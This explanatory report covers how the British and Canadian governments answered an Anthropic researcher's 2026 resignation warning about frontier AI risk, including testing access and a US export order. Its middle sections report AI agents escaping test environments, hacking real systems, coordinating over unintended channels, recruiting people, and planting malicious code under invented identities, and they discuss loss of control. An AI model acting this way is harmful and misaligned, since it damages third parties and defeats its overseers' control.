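# How foreign governments responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

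## Coxon's resignation and the position of governments outside the United States

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives". Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within a day, and several Anthropic employees said publicly that he had described the danger correctly.

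Over the next three months, governments outside the United States faced questions about what Coxon had said. The British and Canadian governments gave the fullest answers, while politicians and researchers pressed for an international agreement. But much of what these governments said and did had other causes, and ministers were already discussing frontier AI before he resigned. During the summer, AI systems had broken out of their tests and into other organisations' computers, and in June an American order had cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models.

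### What Coxon wrote

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of making a language model. The model is trained to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, and it gains most of its knowledge and general ability this way. Coxon's job was to make models more capable. Other teams handle alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

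Coxon set out his case in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything" and gain real power and resources of their own.

The claim that spread most widely came from Coxon's third post. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all", possibly before the end of the decade, and denied that this was marketing. He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people admit to fear in private.

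Coxon gave a different explanation for each company of why people keep building something they think might kill them. He thought many people at OpenAI had never really absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but they believed that no competitor would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said that such a decision should not come out of "a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat. His argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but never called it fake.

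He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared what racing would lead it to do later. The posts therefore gave governments very little to investigate, since they contained no leaked documents or undisclosed incidents. He made no request of any particular government either. In the seventh post, he urged other researchers to think about whether to carry on or to "call for different conditions".

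Coxon came closest to proposing a policy in his sixth post. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories to slow down, but he did not think the world was on course to avoid a global race, and he said preventing one might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he had in mind that Anthropic and OpenAI would first agree on limits between themselves, and wider international agreements might follow. No company can impose such a ban on the others, let alone on laboratories in another country, so this is the part of his message that governments could act on.

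### Hubinger's reply

Within a day of Coxon's resignation letter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, confirmed its account of what Coxon's colleagues think. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and his own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. He gave Anthropic credit for its efforts, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to have one.

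Hubinger also considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, but much of the coverage left this out. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively more capable ones with little or no human involvement. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* quotes him as saying that this process was "happening faster than we thought".

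Anthropic had given some evidence for that worry in June. Fortune (2026) reported on a post by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote that Claude, the company's model, now produced more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark wrote that development was heading towards AI designing its successors unaided, but these figures show only that AI is speeding up the work of the people who build it.

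The argument that fast progress could lead to mass death depends on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If alignment has failed, a system will pursue something its makers did not intend. They can repair this fault while they can still switch the system off or retrain it. Once a system is capable enough to resist, they may not get a second attempt. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, expected that without more robust alignment "we will permanently lose control of it" and most people could then die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

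Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, made similar points in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He attributed their decision to continue to commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise win. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the technology blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Amodei had published an essay the day before in favour of pacing AI development, by which he did not mean a halt to training. He shared much of Coxon's diagnosis but did not support the ban.

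Senior people at Anthropic have now said under their own names that they believe the technology might kill everyone, which settles one of Coxon's claims fairly well. It does not establish whether they are right. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement about a technology that does not exist yet, and is not derived from data. It also covers a different period, running to 2036, while Coxon's claim runs to about 2030.

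The judgement is not unusual in the field. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, has estimated the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, cites the survey results, which predate Coxon's resignation and any share listing.

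### Reach, and the suspicion of hype

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo. Jan Leike's post with a similar warning when he left OpenAI in May 2024 got 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that saw each one. Such warnings were not new. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety at frontier laboratories since 2023, including an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Both paddo and Fortune attribute the difference in views to the replies from current staff. That seems the most likely explanation but not the only one, because Coxon had also arranged some publicity, including an exclusive interview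 that the Wall Street Journal published 18 minutes before the posts appeared.

The timing also made people suspicious. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, and Nolan reported that the listing might come by mid-October and value the company at close to $2 trillion. OpenAI was also preparing to list. Axios reported that some observers read Hubinger's reply as "fear marketing", which would attract investors by suggesting that a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports the charge that the companies want regulation because it would protect the firms that already dominate. The investor Azeem Azhar wrote, in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE, that if Anthropic meant what it said about the risk, the risk had better appear in the prospectus that American law requires a company to publish before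 it lists.

The charge of marketing does not explain Coxon's own motives well. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of irresponsibility in front of a very large audience. The charge is more plausible against the companies, which do profit from a reputation for powerful products. But anyone making it would still have to explain why staff had been saying such things for years, and why a company would let its head of alignment science announce that it has no plan in the weeks before a listing.

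The writer Cal Newport objected on other grounds, calling the rhetoric "brazen, anti-humanist, and, quite frankly, deranged" and arguing that Hubinger was talking about one type of AI system, which readers were mistaking for AI in general. Hubinger would presumably accept the second point, having said that present models carry little risk. The distinction matters for governments because a minister who hears that "AI could kill all humans" might look for a danger in products already on sale, when the warning concerns systems that companies may build in the next few years and the decisions about training them.

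### The incidents of summer 2026

Before Coxon resigned, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced that existing models of theirs had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, covers the two announcements, which came about a week apart during the summer. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves instead of answering one question at a time. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack anyone, as Marks stressed in his reply to Coxon.

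Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards. They could still stop their systems, so they had not fully lost control. But a system had pursued its task in a way that its developers had not intended and would have forbidden, which was a small example of what alignment researchers worry about. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and thought it had made agreements between American laboratories more achievable.

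Foreign governments found the incidents easier to discuss than a probability of extinction, because the incidents had dates and victims. Ministers were already answering questions about them when Coxon resigned. The same week, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it was too late. Statements from that September may therefore have been prompted as much by the escaped agents as by Coxon, and a minister who spoke about AI risk on 9 or 10 September was not necessarily responding to him.

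### Why other governments had little hold on the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so the United States has the most direct authority over what they train. An American politician who agreed with Coxon could propose a law that would bind them, and within a day Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A foreign parliament can tax the companies' local offices, question their executives, and set conditions for products on its own market, as the European Union does through its AI Act. But it cannot order a laboratory in San Francisco to stop the training runs that worried Coxon and Hubinger.

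A foreign government can examine a model closely if the company allows it. Britain has gone furthest in this through the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. Some reports still call it the AI Safety Institute, its name until February 2025. Much of AISI's value lies in testing models before release, known as pre-deployment testing. The Cabinet Office told City AM that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this way in the week before Coxon resigned. AISI was also one of several organisations that red-teamed Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, attacking the model's safeguards to see whether they would hold.

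This gives Britain knowledge that few other governments have, but no veto. Testing rests on voluntary commitments that no law enforces, and AISI needs a company's cooperation to see an unreleased model at all. The American arrangement was also voluntary on paper, although the US government had shown in June that it could compel companies. In mid-September, paddo noted that the review framework Washington had drawn up in August was still voluntary and unpublished.

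On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a directive under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

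The US government cited national security and gave few details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had turned up only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected that a standard like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It said that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

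Anthropic mentioned no exemption for Britain, even though AISI had helped test Fable. On its face, the directive shut out officials as well as customers from Britain and every other American ally.

On 14 June the European Commission said that it was assessing how the US export controls on Anthropic affected European users, and warned that such measures "should not be discriminatory" against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She concluded that Europe had to depend less on foreign technology and called for quick adoption of measures to reduce that dependence, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*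 (2026).

Those measures would take years to produce a European alternative to Fable, and in the meantime the Commission could object and wait. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that it would begin to restore access the next day. The notice, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gave no reason for the change, so it does not show whether European complaints made any difference.

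The June order left foreign governments with conflicting concerns. They had reason to want Washington to restrain dangerous models, since nobody else could do it directly. But the first time Washington used its strongest tool, it cut off their access along with everyone else's, and a government without access to a model cannot check how dangerous it is. Access became an issue again in the week of the resignation. City AM noted a Financial Times report of 9 September that AISI had received no access to Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. The British government had to answer questions about this and about Coxon on the same day.

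## The British government's first answer, 9 September 2026

On 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, set out the British government's view of frontier AI in a written statement to Parliament, which ministers can use to put an announcement on the record without a debate. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described the summer's incidents with AI agents and listed what the government was doing about them. The prime minister and the Cabinet Office repeated much of this on 9 September, so the statement helps explain what they meant.

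### Narayan's statement of 7 September

Narayan wrote that frontier models could increasingly finish long and complex work with no human involvement beyond setting the task. His main evidence was a test result that AISI published in May. AISI had measured how long a cyber task could be before frontier models stopped finishing it reliably, and found that this length had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Most of the newest models were well above that trend. Task length in such measurements normally means the time a skilled person would need. A cyber task might be finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a practice network.

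Doubling every five months multiplies the length by a little over five in a year. Computer Weekly reported an earlier AISI estimate of a doubling every eight months, or slightly less than a tripling in a year. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* in June described "some model capabilities" as doubling every four months, though Kendall may have meant other skills. AISI's figure covers one skill under test conditions, and a model that can carry out a long attack will not necessarily start one that nobody asked for.

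The summer's incidents were more troubling on that point. One agent had broken out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days over a channel their operators had not intended them to use. Some had tried to get real people to act for them.

The government's own testers, at AISI, had also had an incident. They recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards for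 these runs. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

Narayan noted that every incident had happened in testing or development, that some of the tasks were impossible as set, and that some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept operating on that assumption after they reached the real internet. He thought that existing security practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". But he added that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. He probably meant the victims. If so, a company could meet those standards and still have someone else's agent break in, and the controls that would have helped most were those around the agents.

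He described the general danger in one sentence, saying that if AI capabilities advanced faster than the techniques to "secure, control, or reliably direct them", the result could be a significant risk to public safety and national security. This is close to what researchers mean by failed alignment and loss of control, although he used neither term. He had used the second in March, when he told an MP in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that many experts took the possibility of losing control of advanced systems seriously. The September statement did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

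Most of the actions he listed were about defending against attacks and recovering from them:

- £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.
- £210 million to improve the cyber security of public services, and £90 million over three years for resilience in the wider economy.
- A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make critical services such as health, energy and transport manage cyber threats, including those that AI makes possible.
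- Advice on deploying agents securely, which the National Cyber Security Centre had published in August, and a longer-term national defence project called Cyber Shield.
- Tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring in AISI's own tests.

Narayan also promised to consider whether cyber security rules and guidance needed stronger protections for autonomous AI. None of these measures, as he described them, would require a company to submit a model for testing or delay its training. But at an event in Parliament the same day, researchers and lawmakers called for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory basis for AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that examine departments, were also writing to Narayan and AISI. Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, wanted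 AISI's reply by 15 September.

### The model that AISI did not receive

Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Ticong explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is generally available and blocks some sensitive work in cyber security and biology that Mythos 5.1 allows vetted researchers to do. AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 after its release like any other customer, but that would not show its testers what the model could do with the blocks relaxed.

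The Financial Times reported on 9 September that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1 before its release but AISI had not. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises the newspaper as claiming that this was the first time anyone had kept a major model from AISI before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* gives a narrower version of the claim, that this was the first time for an Anthropic model.

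The narrower version is easier to believe. The government does not publish a full list of what AISI tests, so outsiders cannot check the broader version. In January an MP asked whether AISI received the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan (2026) replied, in another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government gave no "running commentary" on models being tested.

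Anthropic had already given AISI access to its models. In September 2025 the company said that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, unreleased configurations, and internal security information. According to Ticong, their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. In April 2026 AISI published its evaluation of a preview version of Mythos. TNW reported that this was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

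By missing the period before release, AISI lost the chance to influence the safeguards before launch. Testers who find a way round them in that period can tell the company while it is still deciding what to ship. If they find it later, the company can still fix it, but approved users already have the model. AISI also had particular reason to want to test Mythos 5.1, because its predecessor had been involved in most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's own tests. In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. AISI had not been able to check this result before launch.

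By 10 September, Anthropic had not explained its decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Paul Jones, 2026) quotes the launch post, in which Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". The company said it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners, "as quickly as possible". This suggests that the US government had a say in who received the model, but it does not show whether the government had told Anthropic to exclude Britain.

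A rule about American users would not fully explain this either, because Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a US government review, and AISI still got to test it. British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration, according to TNW's account of the Financial Times report. The June export controls make that plausible, since Anthropic had recently learned what Washington could do to it. Anthropic may also have been irritated by AISI's findings about Mythos 5, but there is little evidence of that. Anthropic had acknowledged the episode in August, and on 9 September it published its own review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet.

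The European Union's experience also suggests a general American restriction. Its cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks but had no access to Mythos 5.1. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes the resulting fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

Commentators disagreed about how much one model mattered. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the news "just the start of what is to come" and thought it unserious for Britain to rely on AISI beyond the next two years. In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may regard foreign safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety. He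 said AISI had more overall capacity than the American government's testing body, so excluding it would make the testing worse. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that testing should be compulsory, because an institute that depends on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

TNW also gave the counterargument that a single withheld model may not amount to a policy. It suggested watching whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before launch, a sensible test that nobody could yet apply on 9 September.

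### Prime Minister's Questions

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced MPs that day at Prime Minister's Questions, a weekly session in which they can ask him about almost anything. Coxon had resigned the day before, and Hubinger had replied to him earlier that Wednesday, but the exchange about AI began with the Financial Times report. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about the withheld model, according to *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association report published by AJ Bell.

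Answering a question about Britain's access to a model made for cyber security and the life sciences, Burnham told the House that Davey was "absolutely right that AI poses risks to our national security", and that AI "also could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer". Both remarks fit that question, because a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker to exploit them and a defender to repair them. The headline put the first remark beside Hubinger's warning, so a reader could easily take it as the prime minister's view on whether AI might kill everyone.

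Burnham then said that giving Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation about artificial intelligence within government". He invited MPs "on all sides of the House" to join what he called a crucial discussion. In the Press Association's account, he gave no date or agenda for it.

Narayan was promoted well before the resignation. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, says he took up his post on 20 July. In a letter of 4 September, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a select committee congratulated him on becoming minister for AI "attending Cabinet", which means he sits in Cabinet meetings without being a full member. The change did put AISI under a minister who could regularly raise AI issues, including AISI's problems, with senior ministers.

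The Press Association called Narayan the "AI safety minister", which describes only part of his job. He works jointly for the Cabinet Office, where he oversees AISI, and for the business and science department, where he is responsible for AI innovation and for spreading the technology through the economy. Holding both roles may help him see both sides of a decision, but it also means he would have to press an American laboratory about safety while wanting British businesses to use its products.

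### The Cabinet Office statement

In a longer answer to the press, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said Britain had "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally" and that AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", to make models safer. The spokesperson also said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the week before.

The example was well chosen. According to Paul Jones, OpenAI classed Astra's cyber security capability as "critical", so AISI had just tested one of the models that would most worry a security official. The test also showed that not all American companies had shut Britain out. But it did not help with Mythos 5.1, because testing one company's model reveals little about how another company's model will behave.

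The spokesperson also said that "these risks do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. Britain would keep testing the most advanced models, build a scientific understanding of their risks, and base policy on evidence. The department seems to have given journalists its existing position on AI security, with the Astra test added, rather than a reply to Coxon. ITPro received the same words for an article about Mythos 5.1, and the Financial Times included the line about working with Anthropic in its report on the withheld model. Narayan had also written on 7 September that the risks were transnational and that "no country can address them alone". "These risks" may therefore not include extinction, even though the statement was printed below the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger.

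### What the government conceded, promised and left out

Taken line by line, the answers of 9 September contained one real concession and very little that was new.

| What Burnham or the Cabinet Office said | What it amounted to |
|---|---|
| AI poses risks to national security | A concession to Davey, but less specific than Narayan's statement two days earlier |
| AI could also help to keep people safer | A reason to keep developing and using it, with no measure attached |
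| Narayan has a seat at the Cabinet table | A change made in July |
| MPs of all parties can join the discussion | A new offer, with no date or agenda |
| AISI works closely with Anthropic | A description of the relationship that skipped the model in the news |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | A fact about a different company |
| No country can tackle the risks alone | A case for cooperation, without a proposal |
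| Britain will keep testing the most advanced models | A promise that depends on the companies' consent |

The promise to keep testing was the most important and the least secure, because AISI evaluates models only "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". Narayan (2025) said this in *Artificial Intelligence*, in reply to an MP who asked about compulsory testing. Eight days before the government's answer, Anthropic had shown that a company could withhold a model.

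Neither Burnham nor the Cabinet Office addressed extinction in their reported answers. An MP had already raised the subject with ministers on 20 May, asking Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough when scientists and Nobel laureates were warning of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) has the start of his reply, in which he pointed to existing regulation of AI "at the point of use" and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots. Coxon and Hubinger were worried about what companies train, and rules on how people use a finished product come too late to address that worry.

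The government's answer on 9 September also left out legislation. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a minister in the technology department, had answered a question about mandatory testing by saying that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", which she linked to Labour's manifesto (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Labour was still in power, but neither Burnham, who had since become prime minister, nor the Cabinet Office repeated or withdrew the promise. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a bill prohibiting superintelligence. The government thought the bill's approach was wrong but was exploring future interventions, according to *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, BriefTea's summary of a Guardian report.

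The government also made no public demand of Anthropic and did not publicly use any leverage it had over the company. It did not publicly ask Anthropic to explain itself, supply Mythos 5.1 late, or guarantee access to its next model, though officials may have asked for all of this in private. In committee evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan had told MPs that Britain's general approach, given its size, was to build leverage at particular points in the AI industry rather than try to build everything at home. In the same session, the committee's chair reminded him that the United States had recently delayed British access to advanced models.

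### Proportionate or evasive

The best defence of Burnham is that he addressed the subject Davey raised. Davey had asked about a model with uses in cyber security, so it was right to treat the question as a national security matter. Coxon's posts were about a day old and contained little that a government could check. If Burnham had endorsed or rejected a 10% chance of extinction on the spot, he would have been guessing, and the guess would have been front-page news. The government had also dealt with the summer's real incidents at length two days earlier, so it could hardly be accused of ignoring the subject.

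The government had good reason to be gentle with Anthropic too. A public row over one model could have lost AISI access to the next one, and might have made OpenAI more wary. If the exclusion came from Washington, Anthropic was the wrong party to criticise anyway.

Critics can reply that the Cabinet Office, unlike Burnham, had time to choose its words. It could have said that it took Hubinger's warning seriously and would ask the companies what they knew, without accepting anyone's percentage. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, was already calling for an international treaty. The department instead promised to continue testing the most advanced models and named Anthropic as a close partner. It did not mention that, according to newspaper reports that day, it had failed to test one of those models.

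On Coxon, the defence of the government's answer is stronger than the charge of evasion, because one day was too short to produce a policy on superintelligence and nobody in the reported exchange had asked Burnham for one. The charge is much harder to answer on Mythos 5.1. Davey had raised a specific failure of access, and the reported replies included no explanation of why it had happened or what the government would do to prevent another.

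The government's wording changed little over the autumn. In a written question, the Conservative MP David Reed asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 3 December that AISI had "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment, though he did not name any of them.

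## Canada's answer, September to November 2026

Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, was in Edmonton on 9 September to launch a programme that teaches Canadians about AI. He answered reporters there about Coxon, which Burnham did not do in London that day. Solomon said that the government was closely following the situation at Anthropic, that such warnings were not new, and that regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026), by the Canadian Press. He agreed that there were "real concerns" about the harm AI could do.

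Solomon's regulatory solution was a privacy bill, with a new regulator that would have "the power to hold these big companies to account". On the technical side, he mentioned government spending on AI safety and the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. He added that Canada was working with other countries to protect citizens. The bill and Bengio's project both predated the resignation.

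### Solomon's position from Edmonton to Vancouver

On 16 September, at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal, someone asked Solomon whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he replied. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) points out that this was not a direct answer. He called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". He also said he kept describing the warnings as old to make clear that the government had already acted, not to "discount the seriousness of it".

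The warnings were old, but that has no bearing on whether the government had done enough about them, and senior staff at a leading laboratory had just repeated them under their own names. Solomon had had a week to prepare. He could have said whether he thought extinction was possible or far-fetched without adopting Hubinger's 10%, but his answer fits either view.

The same week, the prime minister, Mark Carney, said a worldwide "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018, would make sense. The G20 countries set up the board after the 2008 financial crisis to look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate national regulators. Its members agree on standards and apply them at home, but the board has no legal power to make them do so.

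Solomon discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and the proposed board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said the board would evaluate models before their release, according to the Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 23 September, reporters in Ottawa asked him whether Canada was leading these efforts. He answered modestly that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", although his prime minister had been promoting the idea to other leaders. He then turned to domestic policy, including proposed regulations on AI chatbots. He used the word "leading" only for Canada's C$150 million investment in Bengio's work, according to the Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

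On 13 October Solomon was in London, where Canada and the United Kingdom renewed an agreement to work together on AI security (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). By 3 November he had finished a visit to Berlin. His department's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) mentions cooperation with European partners, but this time the emphasis is on "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to develop and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers.

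Solomon gave his fullest answer in Vancouver on 10 November, when a reporter asked whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026) reports that he first objected to the idea that Canada had no AI regulation, saying that a company needs approval to release an AI medical device. He then distinguished such products from frontier AI, where he called the alignment problem "a real concern" and described it as a case in which a system "goes rogue and does something else".

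That was more specific than anything he had said in September. He was also more candid about the state of the science. In Edmonton he had said that technical solutions existed, but in Vancouver he said that "to solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI", acknowledging that nobody has solved it yet. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since the Vancouver reporter had asked about the pace of development, not extinction.

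Solomon's policies changed much less. In November he again began with privacy legislation and the new regulator, then turned to safety research and international cooperation. The proposed board was the main addition since Edmonton. None of the reports on these appearances mention him proposing a limit on what companies may train or supporting the temporary ban on capability improvements that Coxon had suggested.

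He also seems to have faced less political pressure than Burnham. The Canadian Press quoted no opposition MP in its reports of 9, 22 and 23 September and described no exchange like Davey's with Burnham. The questions in those reports came from journalists, though opposition parties may well have commented elsewhere.

### The privacy bill and its regulator

Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026, twelve weeks before Coxon resigned. According to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), the bill would replace the federal private-sector privacy law, in effect since 2001, with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It was the Liberal government's third attempt to update the law, after two bills that never passed (Karadeglija, *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week*, 2026). The bill was waiting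 for the autumn session of Parliament when Solomon cited it in Edmonton. On 10 November he still described it as legislation he had tabled, so it had apparently not become law yet.

The bill is mainly about what companies do with personal information. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to the Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). People could ask a company to delete their data and would gain rights concerning automated decisions about them. The bill would also restrict surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses data about a customer to set that customer's price. Solomon said in Vancouver that it would also help people get AI deepfakes taken down.

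Accounts of the penalties differ. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives a maximum of C$10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue. Parliament Audit gives C$25 million or 5%, and *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* (Stan, 2026) also gives C$25 million as the maximum fine the regulator could impose. The most likely explanation is that the bill has two tiers, with the higher maximum for the most serious breaches. The government's previous privacy bill had two tiers with the same figures.

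For a large AI company, the percentage would matter far more than the fixed sum. On global revenue of C$50 billion, 3% would be C$1.5 billion and 5% would be C$2.5 billion. Fines of that size would give the regulator real power over a foreign company operating in Canada, so Solomon had some basis for saying it could hold big companies to account.

Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* describes a powerful regulator that would oversee online safety and privacy, and reports that some experts praised the plan while others were concerned. The existing privacy watchdog, which is independent of the government, would not enforce the new law. Parliament Audit counts this among the bill's main drawbacks.

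The bill affects the development of AI models only through the personal information in their training data. Companies train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and a privacy regulator can ask whether they were entitled to collect the personal information it contains. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI on such grounds in 2023, under the existing law. But the reported contents of C-36 don't address what worried Coxon. Nothing in them would limit how capable a model may become, require tests for dangerous abilities, or stop a company from using a model to design its successor.

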